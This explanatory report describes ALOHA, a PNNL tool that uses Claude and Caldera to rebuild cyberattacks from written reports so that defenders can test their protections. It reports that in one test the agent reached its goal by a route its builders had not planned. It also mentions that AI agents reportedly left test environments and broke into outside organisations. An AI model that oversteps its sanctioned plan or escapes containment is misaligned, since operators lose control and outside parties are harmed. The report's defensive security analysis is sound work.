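# ALOHA, the AI tool from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory that emulates cyberattackers

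## What adversary emulation is and what PNNL built

ALOHA is a research tool that turns a written description of a cyberattack into a working version of that attack, which defenders can run against test machines to check their protections. Researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US Department of Energy laboratory in Washington state, built it around Claude, a large language model (LLM) from the AI company Anthropic. They connected it to Caldera, an open-source platform for running emulated attacks. The name is short for Agentic LLMs for Offensive Heuristic Automation.

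ALOHA is meant to speed up the work of re-creating cyberattacks to test defenses. According to PNNL's *Generative AI Speeds up Cybersecurity Defenses* (2026), the news release that introduced ALOHA, a defender usually learns about an attack from a text document, and someone then has to re-create the whole attack before anyone can test against it. Programmers sift through hundreds of tools to do this, which can take weeks and cost tens of thousands of dollars. A company that has spent that much has little incentive to share the result with others who face the same attacker. In an interview for SIGNAL Media's *AI Reinvents Complex Cyber Attack Replication for Critical Infrastructure Protection*, Loc Truong, the data scientist who leads the project, said that reproducing one common kind of ransomware attack has taken teams of experts from a few weeks to months.

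### Four ways to test one company

Companies test their defences in several ways, and people often mix up the names. An imaginary bottling company has forty employees, an office network, a file server, an online shop, and a filling line where a few small controllers open valves and start pumps. The filling line is operational technology (OT), which means computers and controllers that run physical equipment, unlike office machines that only handle information.

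The cheapest check is a vulnerability scan, which is almost entirely automated. *Vulnerability Scanning*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines it as a technique for identifying machines, their attributes and the weaknesses associated with them. The bottler would get a list: two missing security updates on the file server, an outdated program behind the shop, and a printer with its factory password. The list would not show whether an intruder could actually use these weaknesses.

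IEEE's *Penetration Testing* distinguishes a scanner, which lists known weaknesses, from a penetration test, which checks whether an attacker could chain and exploit them to achieve something that matters, such as administrator access. The US government's catalogue of security controls, reproduced in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 CA-8*, assigns this testing to people with demonstrable skills and experience, working within agreed limits on time and resources. At the bottling company, a tester might exploit one of the missing updates to get onto the file server, move from there to the payroll records, and write up the route.

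Red teaming widens the test to the whole organisation, including its staff. NIST's *red team* defines one as a group authorised to emulate a potential adversary's attack, in order to demonstrate the impact of a successful attack and what works for the defenders. A red team might try to reach the bottler's filling line by any agreed means, without warning the two people who run its IT. The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026) shows how much depends on such staff. Red teams from CISA, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, gained control of two organisations' networks at the level of the central account system. Only one of the two security teams detected and contained the initial intrusion.

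Adversary emulation starts from a known attacker or attack. Anthropic's own account of the ALOHA project, *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure*, describes emulation as modelling a specific threat actor or attack against a network to understand and improve the defences. Suppose a ransomware gang has shut down another bottler, and investigators have published what the gang did. The forty-person company would run the same steps, in the same order, on test machines set up like its own. It would learn which steps succeed and which set off an alarm.

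Emulation catches things that a scan misses. Hackländer-Jansen, Uetz and Henze point out in *Bounty Hunter* (2026) that scanning and penetration testing usually have a narrow scope and concentrate on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, whereas emulation covers the full life cycle of an attack and tests the countermeasures along the way. Much of what a gang does after getting in requires no software flaw. It logs in with stolen passwords, looks around and copies files, and a company with a spotless scan could still fail to notice any of that. The result of an emulation is narrow, though, because stopping one gang's attack is only weak evidence that the company could stop another's.

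These methods overlap. NIST uses the verb "emulate" in its definition of a red team, and a red team can spend its exercise emulating one particular gang. In adversary emulation, though, the tester follows a script somebody else wrote. That makes the test repeatable, so defenders can change a setting and run the same attack again. Unlike an improvising penetration tester, the tester also has to consider fidelity, or how closely the rebuilt attack matches the original.

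### Describing what attackers do

Copying an attacker requires a way to describe its behaviour, and the field usually uses tactics, techniques and procedures (TTPs). NIST's *Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures* treats these as three levels of detail, from tactics, the most general, to procedures, the most specific. MITRE, a US non-profit that does research for the government, defines a tactic as the "why" of an action and a technique as the "how" in its *Frequently Asked Questions*. In the bottling example, the gang's tactic is to get passwords, its technique is to copy stored credentials off a computer, and its procedure is the exact way it does so, including the program it runs. An attack chain is the ordered series of such steps from the first foothold to the goal.

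MITRE keeps a public catalogue of this behaviour called ATT&CK. It began in 2013 as a record of what skilled intruders did inside Windows networks, for a research project on detecting attackers who had already got in. MITRE draws the entries mainly from published threat intelligence and incident reports, so the catalogue covers what defenders have seen and written up. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), the October 2026 version has 15 tactics and 227 techniques for office and cloud systems, and 12 tactics and 78 techniques for industrial control systems. A third list covers mobile devices. The new entries include campaigns against US water utilities, the kind of target PNNL's researchers had chosen for their test the year before.

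PNNL wrote that a complex attack chain might include 20 different tactics encompassing 100 steps, but none of ATT&CK's three lists has 20 tactics. PNNL may have meant an attack that crosses from office computers to industrial controllers and so draws on two lists, or it may have used "tactics" loosely for techniques. The number is best read as a rough indication of size.

ATT&CK describes behaviour but does not run anything. That is Caldera's job.

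### Caldera, and what it leaves to people

MITRE launched Caldera nearly a decade ago. The software, available from the project page MITRE's *Caldera*, has a central server with a web interface, and plug-ins that add features such as ready-made collections of attacker behaviour. Small programs on the test machines report to the server and carry out its instructions. MITRE says the plug-in for OT, released in 2023, grew out of earlier work on automating emulation in the Control Environment Laboratory Resource (CELR), a set of working models of infrastructure that CISA uses for cybersecurity tests and training. PNNL later tested ALOHA, which uses a language model, in the same facility.

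Caldera already automates a good deal. Hackländer-Jansen and colleagues count more than 1,700 attack actions in its library. With its most advanced planner, a user assigns reward values to certain actions, such as stealing sensitive files, and the software works out a sequence that leads to them, collecting the information it needs along the way. The researchers also note that the library covers only what an attacker does after breaking in, and that repeated automated runs generally produce identical sequences. They built their own planner for Caldera to fill such gaps, so they have a reason to stress its shortcomings, but they still judge Caldera the most suitable platform for practical use.

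People have to do the rest. According to PNNL's release, someone must enter many parameters by hand, especially when the attacker tailored the attack to a particular platform. Repeated runs also produce new errors that usually need a person to diagnose and fix. Someone also has to provide a safe place to run the attacks, since Caldera's developers strongly advise keeping its server on a secure network and off the internet.

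ALOHA's developers say it takes over nearly all of that manual work. They also want to bring emulation within reach of smaller organisations, an aim MITRE had already set out for Caldera in 2024. Caldera has since begun moving to the Apache Software Foundation. It entered the foundation's incubator, a programme for new open-source projects, on 19 December 2025, about three weeks before PNNL announced ALOHA, according to Apache's *Caldera Project Incubation Status*. MITRE stated in *Ready for the Next 250 Years* (2026) that it will stay actively involved in Caldera's development.

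### What the language model adds

A language model on its own only produces text. It reads and writes in tokens, which are often parts of words, and vendors usually charge by the token. To let the model act, developers surround it with a scaffold, which is software that gives it instructions and tools and feeds back the results. The model and scaffold together make an agent, which repeatedly chooses an action, carries it out through a tool and reads the result. Caldera's developers also use the word "agent" for the small programs on the test machines that run commands from Caldera's server, but those are not AI agents in this sense.

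PNNL wrote the scaffold for ALOHA. Anthropic describes it as a way to quickly translate plain-language requests into complex attack chains, partly through ready-made code tools that make it easier for Claude to act on a computer network. Axios' *National labs are quietly making breakthroughs in AI-powered cyber defense* (2026) gives the clearest public account of how the work is divided. An analyst types in a description of a real or hypothetical attack. Claude expands it into a detailed sequence of executable steps, and Caldera runs them against a test network. ALOHA monitors the run, checks whether each step had its intended effect, and changes the next action if the attack gets stuck.

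That last part is the main difference from a fixed script. If a scripted attack meets an unexpected setting on the bottler's file server, it stops there until somebody fixes the script, whereas an agent can try something else. PNNL reported that in one test, ALOHA generated a million tokens while working through a multi-step attack from simple written guidance. That figure measures how much text the model produced, not how many steps worked or how many attempts they took.

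### The defender's four steps

PNNL illustrates the defender's work as a timeline with four stages:

1. A report of an attack arrives.
2. The defender rebuilds the attack.
3. The defender runs the rebuilt attack against the defences.
4. The defender updates the defences if necessary.

The first stage usually begins with a threat intelligence report, which NIST's glossary defines as a prose document describing TTPs, attackers, and the systems and information they target. These reports have gaps. When MITRE wrote sample plans for emulating known groups, it found many reports on malware and on how intruders first got in, but few on how they linked their techniques together. MITRE's *Adversary Emulation Plans* filled those gaps with a sample sequence that drew on its staff's general experience of red teaming. The bottling company, working from a published account of the gang, would face the same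 gaps.

PNNL's drawing shows ALOHA only at the second stage, rebuilding the attack, but in the written account ALOHA also launches the rebuilt attack in an isolated, offline environment to test whether newly installed protections stop it. Defenders then strengthen what failed and ALOHA attacks again, so the last two stages of the timeline form a loop. Rebuilding the attack becomes more useful with each round, because a company that has it in runnable form can repeat the test after every change.

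People still do most of the fourth stage. The version of ALOHA that Truong described in IT Brew's *ALOHA tool uses GenAI to emulate adversaries* suggests defences as well as running attacks, but staff at the bottling company still have to decide whether a suggested rule would also block the accountant's legitimate file transfers, and then install it.

### The project so far

Truong received funding in late 2024 and had an early prototype in early 2025, IT Brew reported. The money came from PNNL's Generative AI for Science, Energy, and Security investment programme. Kristopher Willis, a cybersecurity researcher, works on the project with Truong. Willis has competed in the Capture the Flag finals at DEF CON, a large hacker conference, and said that every team at the most recent finals was using AI to help with its attacks. PNNL also credits researchers Dalton Arford, Tim Doster, Phillip Huang,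 Henry Kvinge, Jeff Morrow and Tim Stavenger.

In summer 2025 the team tried ALOHA, using Claude Sonnet 4, on a model water treatment plant at CELR. PNNL estimates that ALOHA rebuilt a complex attack there in three hours instead of several weeks. PNNL is one of two national laboratories that manage the CELR platforms for CISA, so it could supply a physical test site more realistic than anything an AI company would have had, along with the security expertise and the scaffold. Anthropic gave PNNL access to Claude and got outside testing of its technology in return. Marina Favaro, Anthropic's national security policy lead, said this testing feeds into the company's safety processes.

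PNNL announced the work on 8 January 2026, and Anthropic published its own account the same month. Axios covered the project on 13 January. On 6 February, IT Brew reported on a demonstration in which Truong typed a short request in English. ALOHA's first attempt failed, but it then completed the request another way. The demonstration still used Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic had by then said was no longer one of its frontier models.

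### What kind of evidence there is

Public information about ALOHA comes from a news release, an article by the partner company, Anthropic, and a few press reports. These sources overlap heavily. Anthropic thanks Truong and Willis for sharing the data behind its article, and SIGNAL Media combined an interview with the two men with material from PNNL and Anthropic. The figure that several accounts give for the water plant test is therefore one team's estimate. IT Brew adds a firsthand account from a reporter who saw the tool work, though only on one small task. It also quotes an outsider, Justin Turner of the consulting firm Protiviti, who thinks a platform of this type could let smaller teams test themselves more often and more realistically. The article does not mention any trial of the tool by Protiviti.

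As of early December 2026, searches turn up no technical paper on ALOHA and no released code. Willis has said he is reluctant to promise that the tool will become open source. Outsiders therefore cannot inspect the scaffold or repeat the water plant test. By contrast, Hackländer-Jansen and colleagues published a paper on their Caldera planner and released its code, withholding only the sensitive attack actions for ethical reasons.

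## Turning a written attack report into a runnable test

Investigators write attack reports for human readers, so the reports leave out details a computer needs to repeat the attack. An investigator might write that the intruders took an administrator's password and used it to reach a file server. To turn that into a runnable test, someone has to decide which program will take the password, from which machine, and what to do if the program fails on the test network. PNNL built ALOHA to make most of those decisions.

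### Rebuilding an attack by hand

MITRE's advice to security teams that want to emulate a particular attacker, which Strom, Schulz and Nickels (2021), in *Getting Started with ATT&CK*, set out, has five steps:

1. Gather intelligence about the attacker, both from the organisation's own records and from published reports.
2. Match each behaviour to a technique in ATT&CK.
3. Arrange the techniques into the order in which the attacker works.
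4. Find or develop tools that reproduce each technique.
5. Run the attack, in close contact with the people who defend the network.

Much of the early work is reading. *Automatic Mapping of Unstructured Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2022) gives the example of FIN6, a criminal group. To describe how the group operates, the Center for Threat-Informed Defense, a research centre linked to MITRE, had to collect and analyse reports from several organisations, including Visa and the security company FireEye. Such reports come in different formats, cover different parts of an attack and can be long. In *Fully Automated End-to-End Adversary Emulation* (2026), Choi, Lee and colleagues tested their own system, which does a similar job to ALOHA, on eleven reports from South Korea's internet security agency. The reports averaged 41.5 pages, and the agency had already organised them by ATT&CK tactic, which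 many publishers do not do.

This reading produces an ordered list of techniques, but the team can't run it yet. Strom and colleagues suggest that the team ask how the group used each technique, whether it changed its method to suit the victim's systems, and which tools could replicate it. At the bottling company, the list might include copying stored passwords off an office computer. Several programs can do that, and they leave different traces. If the tester picks a program the gang never used, the company may test an alarm against the wrong traces. The tester has to make this choice for every step of a long attack, which leads to the search through hundreds of tools that PNNL described.

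The addresses, account names and file locations in a report belong to the original victim, so the tester also has to replace them with equivalents from the test network. Then the tester runs the attack and usually finds that parts of it do not work. Choi and colleagues note that the same command may succeed or fail because of small differences in the operating system, the security settings or the network, and that an early failure can make everything after it fail. If the bottler's tester fails to obtain the password, the later attempt to log in to the file server will fail too, even if the server has no protection. The tester has to find the first step that failed, fix it and start again.

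As one measure of how slow this work is, Choi and colleagues report that ATT&CK Evaluations, a programme that tests security products against emulated attackers, published only 14 runnable scenarios between 2019 and 2025, all built by hand. That count covers only one programme's public output. Companies rarely publish the scenarios they build for their own use, so nobody knows the total.

### Why Caldera does not remove the work

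Caldera automates the last of MITRE's five steps and helps with the fourth. Its basic unit is the ability, which the documentation page *Learning the terminology* defines as a specific implementation of an ATT&CK technique. An ability holds the command to run, the kinds of machine it works on and any extra files it needs. A user groups abilities into an adversary profile, which represents one attacker, and picks a planner, which sets the order in which the abilities run.

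Most abilities are templates with blanks. Caldera fills the blanks with facts, its term for pieces of information about a given computer, such as an account name. It can collect some facts during a run by reading the output of earlier steps. If a fact an ability needs is missing, Caldera does not issue the instruction.

Before starting the test, someone at the bottling company would therefore have to choose the abilities, check that each one resembles what the gang did, write new ones where the library has no match, and supply any facts that the run will not collect. Three MITRE researchers who described Caldera in 2022 said that writing an ability takes relatively little code. The library held nearly a thousand abilities at the time and has grown considerably since, so testers have fewer to write but more to search through.

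Better planning software has not solved the problem either. Early versions of Caldera could work out a route to a goal, but this required a formal description of what each action needs beforehand and what it changes. The MITRE researchers said new abilities arrived faster than they could write those descriptions. The planners supplied in 2022 instead went through the whole profile, either in a fixed order or in stages. Caldera's newer reward-based planner can again choose its own sequence, but it does not read attack reports and can only choose from abilities that people have already written.

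Researchers disagree about how well Caldera handles failures. Choi and colleagues list it as having no recovery from failures, while Hackländer-Jansen and colleagues credit it with reacting to unexpected results during a run. Both can be right, because Caldera can use information it gathers to select a different stored action, but a person has to rewrite a command that fails because it does not suit the machine.

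### How ALOHA does the same job

PNNL, Anthropic and Axios each describe part of ALOHA's workflow. Their accounts are mostly compatible, but they differ in how detailed they are and sometimes attribute the same work to different parts of the system.

| Stage | PNNL | Anthropic | Axios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst's input | A text description of an attack that has occurred | Plain-language prompts | A plain-language description of a real or hypothetical attack |
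| Expansion into steps | ALOHA re-creates the steps | The scaffold helps turn prompts into attack chains | Claude produces a detailed, executable sequence |
| Execution | ALOHA launches the attack and works with Caldera | Claude acts through pre-built tools; no mention of Caldera | Caldera runs the steps on a test network |
| Observation | ALOHA encounters errors; no further detail | Claude receives a report that a tool has failed | ALOHA checks whether each step had its intended effect |
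| After a failure | ALOHA generates its own fix | In one run, Claude switched to another method | ALOHA adjusts the next action |

The analyst's description can apparently be almost any length. In the IT Brew demonstration it was a single short request, while Willis told SIGNAL Media that ALOHA could process a leaked ransomware manual of 30 or 40 pages. PNNL presents the tool as a way to respond to an attack that has already happened. Axios reports that it can also emulate hypothetical attacks, which would let the bottling company test a scenario of its own, such as a thief who starts from the online shop and tries to reach the filling line.

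ALOHA then expands the report into steps, which is where a language model adds most to Caldera. According to Axios, Claude does this from "its own knowledge base", but Axios does not explain whether that means what the model learned in training or a collection of documents that PNNL attached to it. Anthropic gives more of the credit to the scaffold and its pre-built tools. The two accounts are compatible, since a model could decide what to do and then use a ready-made tool to do it, but they leave unclear how much of a typical attack PNNL's programmers had prepared in advance.

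The published design of Choi and colleagues' system shows how much the expansion can involve. Their model first reads the report in chunks and lists the attacker's goals, leaving out details specific to the original victim. It then combines that list with a security operator's description of the test network, which includes addresses, operating systems, installed software and user accounts. From these, the model produces commands and works out which ones must run before others. Finally, the system converts the commands into Caldera abilities and a profile. ALOHA may work quite differently, but it must get information about its target from somewhere, because Willis said in PNNL's release that it adapts attacks to particular hardware, software and environments. Some of that information might come from the analyst's description, which, according to Axios, includes what happened across the company's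 systems.

A model's output at this stage is worth checking. Hackländer-Jansen and colleagues reviewed earlier systems built on language models and found that the models struggled to keep track of what each action requires and what it changes. The models also sometimes made things up, relied on outdated knowledge of software flaws and favoured certain methods, such as guessing passwords by brute force. The researchers concluded that emulation is still mostly manual, but PNNL said that ALOHA automates almost the entire process. The review did not cover ALOHA, so it does not directly contradict PNNL, but an outside test of ALOHA should look for the same faults.

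The accounts differ most on how the attack is executed. Axios says Claude writes the steps and Caldera runs them. PNNL says only that its technology works "in concert with" Caldera, and Anthropic describes Claude acting on the network through tools without mentioning Caldera. Caldera could be one of those tools, or Claude could have other ways of reaching the test machines. If every command went through Caldera, its records would cover the whole attack; otherwise, the analyst would need a second set.

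Axios is also the only one of the three to report that ALOHA evaluates whether each step had its intended effect. This is a stricter test than checking for error messages. For example, a command to copy the bottler's payroll files might finish without an error but copy an empty folder. Software that checked only for errors would count that step as a success and continue the rebuilt attack without any files to steal. Neither Axios nor PNNL explains how ALOHA evaluates the effect of a step.

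When a step fails, PNNL's wording suggests that ALOHA repairs it, while Axios's suggests that ALOHA changes what it does next. A repair is enough for a mistyped command, but ALOHA would need another route if the first were blocked. The system that Choi and colleagues built sorts failures into four types before attempting a repair: badly formed commands, missing files or unreachable machines, steps that lack permission or depend on an earlier failure, and commands that time out. It then gives the model the error, the original command and a record of previous attempts to make repeated mistakes less likely. It stops after three rounds.

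Those types of failure mean very different things to a defender. A missing file is usually the tester's problem. A refusal of permission may mean that the company's protection is working, and a real attacker would look for a way around it. If an automatic retry gets past the refusal, that result is useful, but the bottling company also needs to know that its defences blocked the first attempt.

According to Axios, the analyst can then change the defences and replay the attack until satisfied with the outcome. Truong called the process "click and go" in PNNL's release, but said in the same statement that the expert does not have to carry out quite as many operations. The second, milder claim fits better with PNNL's description of ALOHA as working with guidance from a person.

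### The IT Brew demonstration

IT Brew reported on one attempt from start to finish, including a failure and a retry. Truong connected ALOHA to a test computer, Claude Sonnet 4 and Caldera. He then asked in ordinary English for the network address of a Linux machine. A network address identifies a computer to others on the same network, and intruders look for addresses to find other computers they could attack.

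When ALOHA's first method did not get the address, it tried a different one, which worked. IT Brew does not mention Truong diagnosing the problem or rewriting anything between the two attempts. A tester working by hand in Caldera would have read the failed result, thought of another way to get the address, edited the ability or found a different one, and tried again.

This was an easy case, since a Linux administrator could have found the address in moments. Truong gave ALOHA no report to interpret and no steps to put in order, and the request had one correct answer that anybody could check. The demonstration shows that the retry can work on a single step, but it gives little support to Truong's broader claim that ALOHA can simulate anything a person can describe in English. IT Brew lists other actions the tool can imitate, including uploading data, installing software and destroying assets,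 but the article follows only the address request from start to finish.

ALOHA also kept a log of the tools it used and the commands it ran. Because ALOHA can change its own method, and both methods would have produced the same address, an analyst needs the log to tell which one worked. At the bottling company, the analyst could also compare the log with the company's own monitoring to see whether either attempt had raised an alarm. IT Brew does not mention whether the log records why ALOHA changed methods.

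### When a pre-built tool failed

A more serious example comes from the water treatment plant test. PNNL's researchers gave Claude a pre-built tool for getting past a Windows security feature. According to Anthropic, the tool was sometimes unreliable, and in one run it failed. Claude received a report of the failure, switched to a different, publicly known method, and reached its goal. Anthropic called this "notable resourcefulness".

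Truong told SIGNAL Media about a failure in the same test and gave a different cause. The attack was supposed to give an ordinary user privileged access, meaning wider control over the computer. One step required the system to download a file the team had prepared, but a disrupted network connection prevented this. ALOHA's automatic retry feature went back to the text description of the attack and kept trying until it reached the objective without the file, by doing something Truong described as "outside of what we originally planned".

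Anthropic and Truong may be describing the same event. In both accounts, something the researchers had prepared failed, and the system reached the same kind of goal by a route they had not chosen. A broken connection could also be one reason a tool works only some of the time. SIGNAL Media printed the two explanations one after the other without saying whether they referred to one failure or two, and neither PNNL nor Anthropic has published a log that would show which is correct.

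Anthropic, which sells Claude, emphasised the model's ability to notice a failure and think of an alternative, while Truong, who built ALOHA, pointed to the retry feature and the written description that it fell back on. Both probably contributed, since Claude needed the scaffold to report the failure and give it another turn, and the scaffold needed a model that knew another method. If Claude deserves most of the credit, another team might get similar behaviour from a good model and a simple scaffold, but if PNNL's retry design mattered more, that team would need details that PNNL has not released.

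The episode is good evidence that ALOHA can get past a broken step in a demanding setting, but weak evidence of how often it does so, because Anthropic described only one of several runs and did not report how the others went. ALOHA may also reach the goal without reproducing the attack, if it substitutes a method that the original attacker would not have used.

### What PNNL has not made public

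PNNL's release and the accounts by Anthropic and the press leave out most of what another team would need to rebuild ALOHA or measure how well it works:

- the instructions that the scaffold gives Claude, and the prompts that the analysts used at the water plant
- the full set of pre-built tools
- how ALOHA obtains information about the network it is going to attack
- whether every command passes through Caldera
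- how ALOHA decides that a step has had its intended effect
- how often steps fail, how often a retry rescues them, and how many times ALOHA tries before it gives up
- which model it uses now (Truong told SIGNAL Media that the team follows new models and updates ALOHA to match, but the last version named in public was Claude Sonnet 4)
- the points, if there are any, at which a person must approve an action

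Criminals could use a collection of working attack tools, and perhaps the prompts, so PNNL has an obvious reason to keep those private. But it could publish the error rate without giving an attacker anything to run, and prospective users need that figure most. If one step in fifty required human help, the bottling company could leave ALOHA to work through an attack and check on it occasionally. If one step in five did, an attack of 100 steps would need help about twenty times, and the company would still need someone who knew how to give it.

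The approval points matter because ALOHA can depart from its plan. PNNL mentions guidance from a person, which could mean that an analyst approves each risky step, or only that an analyst types a description and reads the log afterwards. In the second case, the analyst would learn about an improvised action only after ALOHA had carried it out.

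## Running the test and improving the defences

A rebuilt attack can do the same damage as the original because it carries out the same actions, and ALOHA can imitate actions that destroy assets. If the bottling company ran the gang's ransomware attack on its working network, it might lose its order files or stop its filling line. PNNL therefore has ALOHA launch the rebuilt attack in a "siloed, offline environment", away from systems that people depend on.

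Isolation matters more for ALOHA than for a fixed script, because ALOHA may take an action that nobody planned. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed in 2026 that other AI agents had left their test environments and broken into outside organisations.

PNNL has not explained how an offline test can use Claude, which normally runs on remote servers. Perhaps the test machines have no outside connection while the computer running ALOHA keeps a single link to the model. A company repeating the test would need to know which connections stay open.

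### What a copy leaves out

PNNL's release says that ALOHA attacks "the original target system" offline. That could mean either the original machines, disconnected, or a copy of them. A company that fills bottles every day can't disconnect its filling line for long, so it would need a copy, and the test result would depend on how closely the copy matched the real line.

Suppose the bottler's staff build the test file server from a fresh installation. The real server has been running for nine years, and a forgotten settings file on it contains an administrator's password in readable text. An attack that looks for such passwords would succeed on the real server but fail on the copy, so the company would wrongly conclude that it was protected. Such passwords are common enough that CISA's red teams found them at both organisations they tested in 2026, according to The Hacker News. A copy can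 also be weaker than the original, for instance if it lacks a recent update. The company would then waste time on a problem that its real server does not have, but this is less dangerous.

Industrial equipment is harder to copy than office computers. Cybersecurity Dive reported that operators of critical infrastructure typically run highly customised hardware and software and often struggle to test changes on it. PNNL had CELR's physical models, but the bottler might have one spare controller on a shelf, with no valve attached. A test on that controller would not show whether the real valve opens. Truong said an important next step is for people to try ALOHA on different types of systems.

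A copy also has less activity than a real network because it lacks routine traffic such as remote logins, nightly backups and large month-end file transfers. Monitoring software therefore has less to sort through. On a normal working day, with hundreds of other alerts, staff might miss one that stood out in the test.

### Attack, response, repair and retest

PNNL describes a loop in which defenders strengthen whatever failed and ALOHA attacks again. At the bottling company, ALOHA might first run the gang's attack against the copy with the current defences. It copies the payroll files, and no alarm goes off. The staff then restrict the payroll folder to two accounts, return the test machines to their starting state and run the attack again. They have to reset the machines because the first run may have changed a password or setting that makes the second run easier or harder.

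The run before the change matters because an attack that never worked on the copy will also fail after the change, and the company will learn nothing about its new protection. Changing one thing at a time also helps. If the staff restrict the folder, install an update and add an alarm at once, they will not know which of the three stopped the attack. Testing each change separately takes more runs, which is practical only if ALOHA can handle most of the repairs to the attack.

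According to Axios, the analyst decides when to stop. The analyst can stop too soon. For example, if the staff write an alarm that looks for the exact name of the gang's program, it will go off in every retest, but the gang can evade it by renaming the program. ALOHA's tendency to try other methods could expose this weakness, although it also makes runs harder to compare.

### Suggested defences and detection rules

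Willis told IT Brew that ALOHA "hooks into" a team's defensive tools, and Truong said that those tools can generate rules to detect the rebuilt attack. A detection rule specifies which pattern of activity should make monitoring software raise an alert. At the bottling company, one rule might raise an alert when an office account opens hundreds of payroll files within a minute.

According to IT Brew, Truong said the defensive tools generate the rules, so ALOHA may only supply the activity they learn from. The version with suggested defences does more, but PNNL has not published any of the suggestions, named the security products ALOHA connects to or reported how well the rules work.

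SIGNAL Media reports that Willis suggested ALOHA could develop counters for every attack in the leaked ransomware manual, but in the quotes it provides, he only describes building the attacks. He also said that the manual contained wrong commands, which defenders could use as a signature of that gang. This idea is useful for detection, but if ALOHA automatically corrects the gang's mistake to get a step working, a rule based on the rebuilt attack would miss the signature.

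Any new rule should raise an alert during the attack but not during people's ordinary work. The rebuilt attack tests only the first requirement. To test the second, the bottler could run the rule on its real network for a few weeks, with blocking switched off, and count how often the accountant's work triggers it.

### Four outcomes for each step

To improve its defences, a company needs to know what happened at each step of the attack. PNNL has not published a way to score ALOHA's runs, but four outcomes cover most cases.

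| Outcome | What happened | What the defenders should do |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked | A protection stopped the step | Identify the protection and keep it in place |
| Ran and raised an alert | The step worked, and monitoring software reported it | Check that somebody would act on the alert in time |
| Ran unseen | The step worked, and nothing reported it | Add a block or a detection rule, then retest |
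| Failed through a fault | The rebuilt attack or the test set-up was faulty | Repair the fault and run the step again |

An analyst has to compare ALOHA's log with the records of the company's defensive tools to tell which successful steps raised an alert and which ran undetected. ALOHA's log alone doesn't show this, because both kinds of step look like successes to the attacker.

Blocked steps and faulty steps are also easy to confuse. An analyst who saw only the failed download in the water plant test might have credited a defence when the network connection was at fault. Analysts can check for this by switching off the protection on the copy and repeating the step. If the step now works, the protection was blocking it; otherwise, the cause lies elsewhere. Switching off a protection on a working network would be risky, which is another reason to have an isolated copy.

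When an automatic retry gets past a block without raising an alert, the step counts as "ran unseen", because the attacker got through. The analyst should still note the block, or the company might remove a protection that stops some attackers.

### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented and do not come from any test of ALOHA. The bottling company runs a rebuilt attack of 100 steps, with these results:

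- The defences block 25 steps.
- 35 steps run and raise an alert.
- 30 steps run unseen.
- 10 steps fail because of faults in the rebuilt attack.

It would be careless to count every failed step as a success for the defences. Adding the 10 faults to the 25 blocks would wrongly credit the company with stopping 35 of the 100 steps.

The faulty steps never tested the defences, so they should not count either way. Of the remaining 90 steps, the company blocked 25 (28%). Another 35 triggered alerts, so the company blocked or noticed 60 in total (67%). The other 30 ran without anyone knowing.

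Once the tester repairs the 10 faulty steps, the defences might block all, some or none of them, so the company could end up stopping anywhere from 25% to 35% of the 100 steps. The careless report gave the best possible result, 35%, as if the company had already achieved it.

Faults can also distort the comparison between two rounds. If the tester fixes the 10 steps before the retest and they all run unseen, the number of unseen steps rises from 30 to 40, even though the defences are no worse. To measure the effect of repairing the defences, the company should compare the same 90 steps in both rounds and report the other 10 separately.

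The example assumes that ALOHA got a fair attempt at each of the 90 steps. In practice, some steps will fail only because the defences blocked an earlier one, such as the theft of a password. Those failures don't show whether the defences would stop the later steps, so the later steps don't belong in the count. The tester can still test them by giving the emulated attacker the password and letting the attack continue.

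Percentages also give every step equal weight. A single block could end the attack if the gang has no other way forward, while 25 blocks might only slow the gang down if it can work around each one. The company should look at where the blocks fall in the chain as well as how many there are.

### When nobody acts on an alert

The example counts an alert as a partial success, but an alert only helps if somebody responds. Two red-team exercises that CISA described in an advisory on 25 August 2026 show the difference a response makes. CISA ran them at the same time, with similar methods, against a government organisation and a water organisation that had both asked to be tested.

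Starks (2026), in *Water sector passes, government sector fails*, reports that CISA's team got into the emails of the government organisation's security staff and saw that they received low- and medium-severity alerts from the monitoring software but did not respond. Under the four outcomes, those steps would count as "ran and raised an alert", and the organisation would look better defended than it was.

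CISA traced the failure largely to how the organisation worked. Thousands of false alarms from ordinary business hid the real alerts, and many had higher severity ratings than the real ones. The organisation's security teams and monitoring tools did not have access to one another's information, The Hacker News reported. Analysts had no procedure for escalating problems and little authority to act on their own. They dismissed one real alert as a false alarm because they could not find out who owned the machine.

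At the water organisation, three members of staff clicked on a malicious link. The security team examined the resulting alerts and cut off the three machines after 2, 10 and 20 minutes. The organisation then gave CISA's team access to another machine to simulate an undetected break-in. This let CISA test the inner defences, which were weaker. The team reached sensitive business systems and cloud services. It also reached a machine on the border of the OT network, but defenders detected the team and isolated the machine. The Hacker News adds that this machine did not allow outgoing internet connections, so its configuration, as well as the staff, helped to keep the team out of the OT systems.

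If the water organisation had ended the exercise after its early success, it would not have found the problems further in. Some of them were the same as at the government organisation. Both underestimated the risks of their cloud services, and neither had a process for cancelling stolen access tokens, the digital passes that keep a user logged in. (These have nothing to do with the tokens that language models process.)

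CISA advises defenders to learn what normal activity looks like and filter alerts accordingly, remove internal barriers that slow a response, and use security controls suited to the cloud, according to *CISA Rolls Out Red Team Advisory to Sharpen Cyber Defense Practices* (Bennet, 2026). CISA also stressed that processes, communication and organisational structure matter as much as tools. Two exercises aren't enough to determine how much each factor contributed, because the organisations differed in many ways. But the attackers used similar methods in both, so it is hard to attribute the different responses to them alone.

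An offline test would miss most of these problems because the alerts come from a quiet copy and the people watching know that an attack is under way. The bottling company could get closer to real conditions by feeding the test alerts into its normal queue without telling the person on duty, then timing the response. It could also record which of the 35 alerts in the invented example led to action in time. Some of the most useful repairs might not need software. For example, the company could list who is responsible for each machine and agree in advance who may disconnect the filling line at night.

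### The plan to test software patches

So far, ALOHA's developers have used it mainly to test how well a network withstands an attack. They also want to use it to test patches, which are fixes that software makers issue for flaws in their products. A vulnerability scan can often confirm that the patched version is installed, but that version may still have the flaw.

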